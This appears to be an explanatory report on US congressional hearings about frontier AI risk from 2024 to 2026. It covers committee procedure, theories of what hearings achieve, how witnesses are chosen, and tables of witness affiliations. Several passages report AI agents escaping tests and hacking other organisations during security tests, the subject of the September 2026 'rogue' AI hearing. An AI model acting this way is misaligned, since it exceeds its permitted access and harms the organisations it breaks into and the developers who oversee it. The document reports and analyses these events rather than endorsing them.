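# Congressional Hearings on Frontier AI Risk, 2024–2026: Agenda-Setting, Lawmaking and Visibility

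## What a congressional hearing is and the three things it may do

A congressional hearing is a meeting at which a committee of the United States Congress takes testimony from invited witnesses and questions them, usually in public. The two chambers of Congress, the House of Representatives and the Senate, each leave most of their detailed work to committees that specialise in a subject such as defence or taxation. Between 2024 and 2026, several of these committees held hearings on the dangers of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Whether those hearings achieved anything depends partly on what one thinks hearings are for. Political scientists have given three main answers: hearings put problems on the agenda, help members write laws, and give members public visibility.

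The AI hearings were about frontier AI risk, the danger that the most capable AI systems will cause large-scale harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems act against their developers' intentions. Misuse includes a criminal getting a model to plan an attack on a hospital's computers. An AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) acts against its developers' intentions if it breaks into a network nobody asked it to enter. People who want federal rules argue that voluntary promises from developers are not enough, and Congress can bind every developer in the country. It can also decide on preemption, which is when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist, that senators were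 debating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The same day, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

### How a hearing runs

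The chair, who leads the committee or subcommittee for the majority party, decides whether to hold a hearing and has the final say on most of the witnesses. The ranking member, the minority party's senior member, has much less control. A House chair needs the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote to give less than a week's public notice, according to *House Committee Hearings* (2025), a guide from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. Senate committees must also give a week's notice unless they find good cause to move faster.

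According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), senators and their staff work out what information they need and what points they want to get across before they schedule a hearing. Even the official handbook therefore treats a hearing as a way of both gathering information and publicizing a message.

Members usually begin with opening remarks. The chair then introduces the witnesses, who have normally filed written statements in advance and now give a short spoken version. House rules then guarantee each committee member five minutes to question each witness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015). The Senate has no chamber-wide limit, but some of its committees also impose five minutes until every member present has had a turn, according to a companion guide to testimony, *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026).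 Turns commonly alternate between the parties by seniority, though some committees go by order of arrival. Committee staff often draft the questions. A member who spends three of the five minutes on a speech has little time left for questions and answers.

Senate committees must post a transcript or recording of a public hearing within 21 business days. Most committees in both chambers eventually publish a printed record, which can include letters, charts and witnesses' replies to questions that members sent them afterwards. Witnesses' written statements appear much sooner, but they often leave out the questions and answers, according to the U.S. Senate's *Frequently Asked Questions about Committees*, so one has to watch the webcast to see how members responded to the testimony.

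### Four official types, and the simpler question of whether there is a bill

Congress classifies its hearings into four types, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026). Legislative hearings gather information on the subject of one or more bills. Oversight hearings review how the executive branch carries out policy. Investigative hearings look into alleged wrongdoing by officials or private parties, and committees holding them are more likely to issue subpoenas and put witnesses under oath. Confirmation hearings, which only the Senate holds, examine the president's nominees. The types overlap a good deal. An investigation may lead to a bill, and a hearing on a bill may turn into a review of the agency that would enforce it.

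The more useful distinction for judging what a hearing did is whether the committee had a bill before it. A legislative hearing, in this narrower sense, is one on a specific bill or draft bill. A nonlegislative hearing is held without a bill, to explore a subject, oversee an agency or investigate an event. Ban, Park and You argue in *How Are Politicians Informed?* that the difference reflects what the chair wants. Without a bill, the committee has not yet taken a public position and is freer to learn from experts. Once there is a bill, members want to promote it and find out who will support it and who will object.

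Sources differ on which hearings count as legislative. The Congressional Research Service includes some hearings that a committee holds before anyone has introduced a bill, if the aim is to help shape one. The Policy Agendas Project, an academic database of hearings going back to 1946, uses a narrower category called "referral hearings". Under the coding rules in *Congressional Hearings Data Codebook* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2023), a hearing qualifies only if its published summary mentions a bill by name or number, and hearings on draft legislation do not qualify. A session on an unnumbered draft AI bill would therefore be legislative in the ordinary sense but non-referral in the database, so counts from different studies may not match.

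Many congressional hearings do not consider a specific proposal. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2020), in *The Issue Dynamics of Congressional Capacity*, coded 21,830 hearings from 1971 to 2010 by whether the committee was examining a problem, how an existing policy was working, or a proposed solution. Only 44 percent dealt with a proposed solution. For science and technology the share was 31 percent, and it fell faster than for any other subject, by about four percentage points with each two-year Congress. The science figures cover only 309 hearings and end in 2010, so the exact rate of decline deserves little weight. Still, a series of AI hearings without a bill would look fairly normal for a technical subject and would not by itself show that Congress was stalling.

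### The path of a bill

Suppose a senator writes a bill that makes developers pay for damage their AI agents cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the steps the bill would normally have to go through next.

The senator introduces the bill, which gets a number, and the Senate refers it to a committee. Referral depends on jurisdiction, the set of subjects on which a committee may receive and report bills. A Senate bill nearly always goes to the one committee whose jurisdiction covers its main subject, while the House may split a bill among several committees. Many bills get no further, because each committee receives far more than it can handle and the chair picks which to take up.

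If the chair picks a bill, the committee may hold a hearing on it. The formally important step is the markup, the meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. A majority vote sends it on, often with a written committee report that explains the bill's provisions and estimates its cost. Subcommittees can also hold hearings and markups, but only a full committee can report a bill to the chamber. A reported bill goes on a calendar, a list of bills the chamber may consider, but many bills on the list never come up.

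In the House, the majority party's leaders largely decide what reaches the floor, and a simple majority can usually pass it. The House often uses a faster procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes and allows no floor amendments, but a bill considered this way needs a two-thirds vote.

Bringing a bill to the floor is harder in the Senate. The quickest method is unanimous consent, in which a senator asks the Senate to take up a bill and it does so immediately if nobody objects. The Senate can also pass a bill this way. But a single objection defeats the request, and a private warning of an objection often stops the majority leader from asking at all.

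The slow method is subject to the filibuster. Senate rules set no general limit on debate, so opponents can delay a bill indefinitely unless the Senate votes for cloture, the procedure for limiting debate. At least 16 senators sign a cloture motion, the Senate votes on it two days of session later, and it succeeds if three-fifths of the Senate agree, normally 60 of the 100 senators. Up to 30 more hours of consideration follow. The final vote takes only a simple majority, but a bill with 55 firm supporters may never get that far. Supporters may need 60 votes twice, once to start considering the bill and again to bring it to a final vote.

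The 60-vote threshold will remain in the next Congress unless senators change it. Democrats are due to hold 56 seats from January 2027 after their midterm gains, as Greene (2026) reports in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, and they disagree about filibuster reform. If all 56 backed an AI bill, they would still need four Republicans.

If the liability bill passes the Senate, the House must pass exactly the same text. If the House prefers a different version, the chambers send amendments back and forth or appoint a joint committee to negotiate a compromise, and both must approve the result. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, but rarely does. All of this has to happen within the two-year Congress in which the senator introduced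 the bill. A bill from 2025 or 2026 that has not become law when that Congress ends in January 2027 has to start again.

A hearing is one of the few steps in the legislative process that Congress can skip. Except in a few special cases, such as the annual budget resolution, no rule requires a committee to hold a hearing before it acts on a bill. Lewallen and colleagues use the 2017 tax law as their example. The Senate Finance Committee had held several hearings on tax reform in earlier years, but the bill itself never had one, and Republican majorities moved it through Congress in five weeks, with handwritten changes in the margins.

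A hearing also doesn't commit anyone to a markup or a law. Members may not even learn from it what is in the bill. In 2015 the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on a bill against human trafficking. The speakers, four senators and four campaigners, all supported the bill, and none went into much detail. Democrats didn't notice that the bill restricted spending on abortion services until it was about to reach the floor. A long fight followed before the Senate passed it 99 to 0.

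People who have run hearings can be just as sceptical about some of them. In *Committees and Hearings*, Allen (2023) interviewed Kyle Brosnan, a former chief counsel on the Senate's investigations subcommittee who had moved to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Brosnan thought that "show trial hearings" achieve little unless staff have already gathered the documents and interviewed the witnesses. He was more hopeful about hearings where experts discuss a policy with members seeking a bipartisan bill.

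### Three accounts of what hearings do

In the agenda-setting account, which owes most to the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, hearings matter long before there is a bill. A hearing can change which problems lawmakers attend to, how they understand those problems and which committee handles them. If the AI hearings worked this way, committees that had never addressed frontier AI risk should have started to do so after others had. If hearings instead clustered after each alarming news story and stopped when the coverage did, that would count against the account, because committees would only have been following attention that began elsewhere.

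On the lawmaking account, Congress uses testimony to write laws. Most members are not experts on the things they regulate, so they call witnesses who are, and what they learn goes into the text of a bill or persuades them to drop a bad one. Evidence for this account would be a change that a witness proposed and that was added to a bill after the hearing. If a bill leaves markup with the same text it had before the testimony, that is evidence against the account, but it is not conclusive, since the testimony may have won votes for the bill without changing its text.

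In the visibility account, members use hearings to be seen on camera. David Mayhew, another political scientist, used the term position-taking for publicly stating a stance to gain credit, whether or not policy changes. Hearings are a convenient place to do this. Members may also be grandstanding, which means using their time to send a political message rather than to seek information, or signalling to companies, agencies and other lawmakers what Congress may do next. If hearings mainly serve these purposes, members should spend most of their five minutes making statements. This account makes it hard to explain why some members ask technical questions and then pursue the answers in writing after the hearing.

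These accounts offer competing explanations of why hearings happen, but a single hearing, or even a single remark, can fit all of them. At the end of a Senate hearing on AI in September 2023, Blumenthal, then the subcommittee's chair, thanked the witnesses for their help with his legislative framework. "I can go down our framework and tie the proposals to specific comments," he told them, naming Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among the earlier witnesses. Ban, Park and You quote this in *Hearings on the Hill* to show that testimony is useful in lawmaking. The testimony may well have been useful, but Blumenthal was also thanking his guests and promoting his bill on camera. Only a comparison of the testimony with the drafts could settle how much the witnesses had changed.

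The Senate hearing of 30 September 2026 on "rogue" AI agents is just as mixed. AI researchers, legal scholars and cybersecurity experts testified before the Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census, as LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. AI agents are not an obvious subject for that subcommittee, and its interest is the kind of spread that agenda-setting would produce. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, called for new AI regulation and promoted an upcoming bill that would make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). That looks like an early step in lawmaking. It was also position-taking, because it put him publicly at odds with much of his party and with the White House. His subcommittee could not have sent the proposal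 to the Senate floor, because only a full committee can report a bill.

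## How witnesses are chosen

A person can testify before Congress only with an invitation from the committee or under a subpoena, which is a legal order to appear. So Hawley and his staff had to decide whom to call before he could question anyone about rogue AI agents on 30 September.

Committee staff do most of the early work. A 2009 Congressional Research Service checklist for Senate hearings suggests that they write the chair a memo on the need for the hearing, the outcome they expect, possible witnesses and "political considerations". Some of these tasks usually fall to the majority staff, who work for the chair. Staff then look for candidates in government, universities, business and interest groups, and often interview them before the chair sends a formal invitation, according to the Service's guide to arranging Senate witnesses. Other majority-party members can recommend people, but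 Ban and colleagues describe the chair as the gatekeeper who decides which of them testify.

Committees generally try to hear a range of views, but they don't have to, and some hearings feature only one side. The chair can also arrange the order of witnesses, for example so that one can answer the witness before. According to the Senate guide, committees may also invite a celebrity to attract press coverage.

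### The minority's right to call witnesses

The minority party has had a right to its own witnesses since the early 1970s. If most of the minority members on a House committee ask the chair before a hearing ends, they may call witnesses during at least one day of hearings on the same subject. The Senate has a similar rule for every committee except Appropriations.

Members rarely invoke either rule formally. The Congressional Research Service calls the House version a "backstop". The majority normally negotiates and invites some of the minority's choices, knowing that the minority could otherwise demand an extra day of hearings. The usual result is a quota. According to a guide by House Rules Committee Democrats (2011), some committees gave the minority a third of the witnesses and others gave it one per panel. On a panel of four, either formula gives the minority about one witness. A single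 dissenter on an AI panel may therefore be the ranking member's choice, so we can infer little from it about what the chair wanted to hear.

The minority on the House Financial Services Committee invoked the minority witness rule in 2017 and got a second day of hearings on a Republican financial bill, two days after the first. But the chair still sets the date and decides how the witnesses will appear. Brookings' *The minority witness rule explained* (2019) notes that the chair faces no hard deadline, and that a majority which finds the testimony irrelevant can vote to adjourn. More fundamentally, the right applies only once a committee is holding a hearing, so if the chair never schedules one on rogue AI agents, the minority has no hearing to add its witnesses to.

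### Who can issue a subpoena

Most people accept an invitation to testify because it is a good way to publicise their views. Committees can subpoena those who decline, under rules that differ between the House and Senate and from committee to committee (Congressional Research Service, *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas*, 2026).

Most House committees let the chair authorise a subpoena alone. Many require the chair to notify or consult the ranking member first, but the ranking member can't block it. The Energy and Commerce chair, for example, must notify the ranking member and should, where practicable, consult them 72 hours ahead. If the witness refuses to comply with the subpoena, only the full House can authorise enforcement.

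In the Senate, most chairs need the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote to issue a subpoena. This requirement has been disputed on the Senate Commerce Committee, which was late to adopt its rules in 2025. In *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025), the law firm Covington thought the delay was probably because the chair, Ted Cruz, wanted to issue subpoenas on his own. The rules the committee adopted still require the ranking member's approval, but the chair may proceed if the ranking member does not object within 72 hours, and the committee can overrule an objection by a vote.

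The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the parent of Hawley's subcommittee, has more permissive subpoena rules. Its chair can subpoena a witness without consent after giving the ranking member 72 hours' written notice. Its subcommittees may write their own subpoena rules, as long as they notify the full committee's two leaders and normally wait two days.

### Who has testified since 1960

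These rules leave the chair plenty of discretion. To find out how chairs have used it, Ban and colleagues collected the records of 74,082 hearings held between 1960 and 2018, with 755,540 witness appearances, and sorted the witnesses into 18 types by employer or organisation. The shares below exclude the about 3 percent with no recorded affiliation.

| Affiliation | Share of witnesses (%) |
|---|---|
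| Federal agencies ("bureaucrats") | 25.0 |
| State and local government | 10.6 |
| Congress and its support agencies | 9.8 |
| Membership associations | 9.4 |
| Corporations | 8.9 |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5 |
| Nonprofits | 7.5 |
| Trade associations | 6.5 |
| Citizens with no organisation | 2.8 |
| Labour unions | 2.3 |
| Healthcare | 1.7 |
| Agriculture | 1.6 |
| Lawyers and lobbyists | 1.3 |
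| Native American organisations | 1.2 |
| Schools | 1.1 |
| Courts | 0.9 |
| Religious organisations | 0.6 |
| International bodies | 0.4 |

Researchers make up a small share of witnesses at the average hearing, though that share has gradually risen. The total number of witnesses has fallen to about a fifth of its late-1970s peak.

Ban and colleagues also examined which witnesses supply analytical information, meaning testimony about causes, effects and evidence rather than statements of support or opposition. They scored each witness in House transcripts from 1997 to 2016 by counting uses of 134 word stems, such as "estim", "percent" and "correl", and dividing by the total number of words the witness spoke. Federal officials and researchers scored highest, while ordinary citizens and religious representatives scored lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was 0.017, or about 32 extra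 keywords in a testimony of average length (1,923 words).

The keyword score is a crude measure. When two research assistants compared sample paragraphs by hand, their judgements correlated with the scores at 0.6, which is decent but leaves many disagreements. One of the highest-scoring statements in the collection was a witness confirming that "the President's budget proposes a funding level of $100 million". The measure would work particularly badly for AI hearings because its keywords include "risk", "test", "research" and "technolog", so almost anyone who testified about AI safety would score well just by naming the subject.

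The stronger evidence is about who gets invited. Ban and colleagues used about 31,000 House hearings, leaving out oversight, investigative and nomination hearings. They compared hearings that had a bill attached with those that did not, holding constant the committee, the issue and the two-year Congress.

| Affiliation | Average share per hearing (%) | Change when there is a bill (percentage points) |
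|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | 34.8 | −7.6 |
| Think tanks and universities | 9.3 | −1.9 |
| Corporations | 8.1 | −1.6 |
| Labour unions | 2.2 | +0.6 |
| Nonprofits | 6.7 | +0.8 |
| Trade associations | 5.7 | +1.9 |
| Membership associations | 7.8 | +3.1 |
| Congress and its support agencies | 7.7 | +6.2 |

Hearings on a bill also had about two more witnesses and a wider mix of witness types. Most of the table fits Ban and colleagues' argument that chairs want expertise before there is a bill and want to gauge support once there is one. Corporations fit less well, because under the theory committees should want to hear from companies that a bill would regulate, but companies appear less often relative to trade associations once a bill exists. Perhaps firms prefer to let their associations argue for them at that stage.

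Party control also affects who testifies. When the House majority and the president came from different parties, federal officials' share of witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points, while the share of researchers rose by 2.2 points and that of witnesses from within Congress by about one. The drop in officials was concentrated in issues that the president had stressed in State of the Union speeches, and divided government made little difference on other issues. Committees seem to avoid giving the other party's administration a platform on the president's own priorities, and they fill some of the gap with outside experts.

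From 1972 to 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment studied new technologies for congressional committees and helped them sort through competing expert opinions. A new Republican majority abolished it in 1995. Ban and colleagues compared the office's two heaviest users, the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, with the other committees. They found that researchers' share of witnesses at those two fell relative to the rest, even though they had lost this source of advice. The drop was 4.6 points in the first Congress after the reform, from an average of about 7 percent before it. The gap was 1.7 points in the next Congress and 3.7 in the one after that.

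Their explanation is that finding good technical witnesses itself takes expertise. House leaders cut committee staff in the same year, so nobody was left to take over the search. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from two committees, and both got new Republican chairs at the same time, who may have been less interested in academics.

### New issues and old ones

Ban and colleagues put universities and think tanks into one category, which may hide the differences between the two groups' behavior that Dye reports in *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*.

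Dye asks why a committee would ever pick an academic, since academics write for each other, slowly and in technical language, while think tanks and agencies produce short papers for busy staff. Dye argues that think tanks, agencies and advocacy groups avoid problems that Congress may never take up, because they depend on people who expect to see their work used. Professors get tenure for original research whether or not any politician cares about it, so when a new problem suddenly reaches Congress, they are often among the few people who have already studied it. Once the other organisations catch up, committees come to prefer their more digestible advice.

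To test this, Dye needed to measure how new an issue was. The data were short summaries of congressional hearings, and Dye compared each summary with those of earlier hearings in the same broad policy area, in three ways:

- The number of words that had never appeared before. The first financial hearing on cryptocurrency, for instance, would have introduced "blockchain".
- How often, on average, the words in the summary had appeared before, on a logarithmic scale. Routine defence budget hearings score very high.
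- The distance in meaning from hearings over the previous five Congresses. A language model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, a vector. If *h* is the vector for the new hearing and *m* is the average vector for the earlier ones, the distance is 1 − (*h* · *m*) / (|*h*| |*m*|). It is zero when the two vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge.

The first measure is noisy. One of its two highest scores went to a hearing on nominees for the Department of Agriculture, probably because the summary contained many unfamiliar names. The distance measure seems more sensible. Its highest-scoring hearings include one on decontamination after anthrax attacks, and its lowest-scoring hearings are about housing programmes and trade policy.

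Dye then looked at nearly 61,000 hearings from 1969 to 2021, counting as academics only research staff from universities with very high research activity and excluding presidents and deans who spoke for their institutions. Academics appeared at 21 percent of hearings and made up 18 percent of the witnesses at those hearings. Their share was higher when the issue was newer, on all three measures. Each additional new word was associated with an increase of about one percentage point in their share. Their predicted share was about six points higher at a fairly unfamiliar hearing (a distance of 0.62) than at a fairly familiar one (0.30).

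Dye calculated the six-point increase for hearings on science and technology before the House Science Committee. The underlying estimate implies that the same move raises the odds that a witness is an academic by about 43 percent. At an average hearing, where academics are only about 4 percent of witnesses, that would be a gain of roughly one and a half percentage points. The six-point figure may be more accurate for AI hearings, at least in committees that hear from many scientists.

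Think tanks and federal agencies showed the opposite pattern, with smaller shares on new issues than on established ones. This matters for Dye's argument because it means that committees facing an unfamiliar issue were not just inviting more experts of every kind. Dye also found, in line with Ban and colleagues, that the estimated odds of an academic witness were about 30 percent lower at hearings on a bill.

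### What the studies predict for AI hearings

Neither study covers the AI hearings of 2024 to 2026, but together they support fairly definite predictions. Researchers should have been more common at exploratory hearings, and trade associations, unions and membership groups more common at hearings on a bill. Academics should have been prominent when frontier AI risk was new to Congress and less so as it became familiar. Party control should have worked in the same direction, because divided control of the House and the presidency favours researchers over officials. In 2024 Republicans held the House under a Democratic president, and from January 2025 they held both.

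So researchers' share of witnesses should have fallen between 2024 and 2026 even if no chair decided to hear less about safety. Such a fall in the AI witness lists would not by itself show that industry lobbying or a loss of interest in catastrophic risk was the cause.

Dye's argument also implies that academics and other researchers could return as witnesses when a familiar subject raises an unfamiliar problem. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that break out of a test and hack another company were new to most members. If researchers returned then, it would fit Dye's account better than the claim that industry steadily pushed them out.

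On a panel of five, a drop of 1.9 percentage points means about one fewer researcher in every ten hearings. With a few dozen AI hearings at most, one chair's habits could easily hide or imitate effects this small.

It is also unclear where AI safety researchers belong in either scheme. Some work at universities, some at AI companies and many at independent nonprofits. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, could be coded as either a think tank or a nonprofit. Ban and colleagues' results predict that a bill will make its staff slightly less likely to appear if it is coded as a think tank, and more likely if it is coded as a nonprofit. Dye's count of academics would leave METR out altogether, even though its researchers, like Dye's professors, were working on the problem before most of Congress took an interest. AI developers also have much of the expertise on their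 own systems, so committees facing a new AI problem have had an alternative to academics from the start.

### Two attempts to bring in AI chief executives

Two episodes in 2026 show how the chair's power over invitations works and what its limits are. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had hacked other organisations during security tests. On 10 August, 19 House Democrats wrote to House Speaker Mike Johnson, asking him to arrange public hearings at once, with the chief executives of the largest AI companies answering questions under oath and independent experts also testifying (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026).

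Delia Ramirez, who co-led the letter, was the ranking member of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026). That is about as relevant a position as a minority member could have, but it did not let her call a hearing. The decision lay with Johnson and the Republican committee chairs (Stanciuc, *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*, 2026). Johnson had met OpenAI's Sam Altman in June. He called the meeting very good and productive, and spoke of a "light touch" framework for AI.

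The Republican chair of Energy and Commerce could have scheduled a hearing and subpoenaed Altman without anyone else's vote, while nineteen Democrats could only ask. They may have expected a refusal and wanted to put the Republicans' inaction on record, which would make the letter an example of position-taking as well.

Casar also led letters to the two companies. The one to OpenAI had 29 signatories, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026), and asked 23 questions with a deadline of 24 August. Both companies replied, so members of the minority can get some information without a hearing. But on 2 September the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had not released the incident logs the letter had asked for. Casar sent another letter, whereas a chair could have subpoenaed the documents.

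Hawley, the chair, said he invited Altman to the Senate's 30 September hearing on rogue agents and that Altman declined, as reported in Liu (2026), *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Hawley had some interest in publicising the refusal, since he was arguing that companies like OpenAI should pay for the damage their agents cause. Altman may have had legal reasons for staying away, since an advocacy group sued OpenAI over the hack the day before the hearing, though he could well have declined before that.

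Hawley held the hearing without Altman. Chris Painter, METR's president, was among those who told the senators about the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. The rules offered at least one way to compel Altman to appear, because the full committee's chair could have subpoenaed him after 72 hours' notice. But a subpoena is a serious step, and Hawley would have needed a second senator's support unless the subcommittee's rules let him act alone.

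### Do witness lists show what the chair wants?

Altman's refusal supports an obvious objection to studies of this kind. A witness list may seem to reflect the chair's preferences when the chair had few people to choose from, either because company executives declined or because only a few dozen people understood the problem well enough to explain it. This is hard to check because the official record lists only the people who testified, not everyone the staff approached.

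Dye's theory is partly a version of the objection. On this view, staff first screen for people who know the subject, then choose among them by political fit and ease of understanding. When a subject is new, the first step eliminates nearly everyone. Later, when many organisations have something to offer, the second step matters more, and so do the chair's preferences. If that is right, a witness list from 2026 is better evidence of what a chair wanted than one from the first AI hearings.

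Supply can't explain everything. Ban and colleagues compared hearings by the same committee, on the same broad issue, in the same Congress, and the mix of witnesses still changed when there was a bill. A bill doesn't shrink the pool of university experts. It might change who is willing to testify, since a trade association has more reason to ask for a place when a bill threatens its members. The results on divided government are harder to explain by supply. Federal officials are available whichever party runs the House, and an administration would presumably be keen to defend the president's main priorities, yet opposing committees called fewer officials on those issues.

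The best way to check how much chairs shaped the AI panels would be to compare chairs who held hearings on the same problem within a few weeks of each other. They would have had much the same people to choose from, so large differences between their panels would suggest that the chairs' preferences mattered. Publicly disclosed refusals also help show whether a chair chose to leave someone out. Hawley's 30 September panel would look like a decision to hear from OpenAI's critics but not OpenAI if he had not said at the hearing that he had invited Altman.

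## Did AI witness lists shift from safety researchers to industry and security?

In July 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two senior computer scientists who study the dangers of advanced AI, along with Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. In May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee questioned four company executives and no researchers. Comparisons like this one lie behind a common complaint, that Congress stopped listening to safety researchers and turned to industry and security witnesses. As an argument, it runs roughly as follows:

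1. Between 2023 and 2026, the witness lists moved from safety researchers to industry and security witnesses.
2. Committee chairs choose the witnesses.
3. A chair's choice of witnesses reveals what the hearing is for.
4. So the hearings stopped being about frontier AI risk.

Committee chairs choose most of the witnesses, but the rest of the argument is much weaker. The shift from safety researchers to industry and security witnesses mostly disappears when one compares similar hearings, and a panel of company witnesses can spend a whole morning discussing the dangers of AI.

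### Which hearings count

Most AI hearings have little to do with frontier AI risk. The online tracker *Hearings* lists 40 committee meetings between March 2025 and May 2026. Some, including one about protecting the American stone slab industry, are listed only because the subcommittee has "artificial intelligence" in its name. About 25 are about AI. Six of those belong to a House series called "Building an AI-Ready America", and others cover chatbots, copyright, health care and the power grid. Only one title, on AI and biosecurity, plainly concerns large-scale harm from advanced AI. The tracker is incomplete, so one in 25 is not a reliable rate, but it shows that results depend heavily on the rule for including hearings.

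The main count below covers formal committee and subcommittee hearings with outside witnesses. A hearing's main subject had to be either large-scale harm from the most capable AI systems or general rules for such systems. The count includes hearings on general rules because it would otherwise omit the 2023 hearings, which had titles like "Principles for Regulation."

This leaves out several events that might seem to belong:

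- The Judiciary subcommittee's own 2024 hearings on journalism and election deepfakes.
- A March 2025 hearing on how the military could use AI in cyber operations, the subject of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025).
- A House subcommittee discussion in April 2026 that "took a turn toward the existential", according to an article that Rep. Min's office (2026) republished as *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*. It was a roundtable and not a hearing.
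- The December 2026 hearings at which members attacked Nvidia's chief executive over chips diverted to China, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe in *The strongest AI bills yet*.
- A September 2026 House hearing on AI governance. Revell (2026) reports in *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel* that Ro Khanna, a Democrat, led it. Republicans held the House's chairs at the time, so it is hard to know whose preferences the panel reflected.

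A House Homeland Security hearing on 17 December 2025 is harder to classify. Google's written testimony, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2025), described an internal team that constantly attacks the company's Gemini model to find weaknesses. That work mainly protects the model from attackers rather than preventing the model from harming people, so the hearing is excluded. Including it would add at least one industry witness to the later period.

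Three hearings in the table also fail the rule. They are there because the complaint depends on hearings like them, and because they show what happens when the rule is looser.

### The hearings and their witnesses

Each witness has a letter showing their current type of employer. R means a university or an organisation that mainly studies AI. I means a company that builds or sells AI or computing, or a group that such companies fund. S means a company or institute that works on defence against attacks, including biological ones. O covers everyone else. A dagger (†) means that the witness mainly addressed large-scale danger from AI systems or ways to test and control them, regardless of employer. A safety researcher in the full sense has both an R and a dagger.

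| Date | Committee and chair | Hearing | Bill? | Witnesses | In main count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary, technology subcommittee; Blumenthal (D) | Rules for Artificial Intelligence | No | Altman, OpenAI (I†); Montgomery, IBM (I); Marcus, New York University (R†) | Yes |
| 25 July 2023 | Same | Principles for Regulation | No | Amodei, Anthropic (I†); Bengio, Mila and University of Montreal (R†); Russell, UC Berkeley (R†) | Yes |
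| 12 Sept 2023 | Same | Legislating on Artificial Intelligence | Outline only | Dally, Nvidia (I); Smith, Microsoft (I); Hartzog, Boston University (R) | Yes |
| 17 Sept 2024 | Same | Insiders' Perspectives | No | Toner, Georgetown University (R†); Mitchell, Hugging Face (I); Saunders, formerly OpenAI (O†); Harris, California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (O) | Yes |
| 8 May 2025 | Senate Commerce; Cruz (R) | Winning the AI Race | No | Altman, OpenAI (I); Su, AMD (I); Intrator, CoreWeave (I); Smith, Microsoft (I) | No |
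| June 2025 | House China committee; Moolenaar (R) | On AI competition with China | No | Clark, Anthropic (I†); Beall, AI Policy Network (O†); Mahnken, Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (S) | No |
| 17 Dec 2025 | House Energy and Commerce, oversight subcommittee; Joyce (R) | Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology | No | McKnight, Ginkgo Bioworks (S); Pannu, Johns Hopkins University (R†); possibly others | Yes |
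| 4 June 2026 | House Homeland Security, cybersecurity subcommittee; Ogles (R) | The AI Security Landscape | No | Joyce, Google (I); Meserole, Frontier Model Forum (I†); Cable, Corridor Security (S); Guariglia, Electronic Frontier Foundation (O) | Yes |
| 11 June 2026 | Senate Banking; Scott (R) | AI and the American Dream | Chip-export bills pending | Flynn, Information Technology Industry Council (I); Feith, Hudson Institute (O); Rinehart, American Enterprise Institute (O); Myers West, AI Now (R) | No |
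| 30 Sept 2026 | Senate Homeland Security, disaster subcommittee; Hawley (R) | Rogue AI | Hawley announced one the day before | Painter, METR (R†); Hobbhahn, Apollo Research (R†); Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project (R†); Ohm, Georgetown University (R); Gaudette, Dragos (S) | Yes |

The "Bill?" column records bills in the background. None of the ten was a legislative hearing on a specific bill.

The names of the 2023 witnesses come from *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), which lists everyone who testified at the subcommittee's six "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024. The December 2025 row may be incomplete because the press release *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2025) quotes only two witnesses. The name of the fourth witness on 4 June 2026 comes from the transcript in *House Subcommittee on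 Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026).

### What the count gives

Here are the totals by year for the main count, followed by two wider totals that include the off-topic hearings on each side.

| Period | Hearings | Witnesses | Research (R) | Industry (I) | Security (S) | Other (O) | Mainly on danger (†) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
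| 2024 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2025 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2026 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| All six Judiciary hearings, 2023–24 | 6 | 21 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| All six later hearings in the table, 2025–26 | 6 | 22 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

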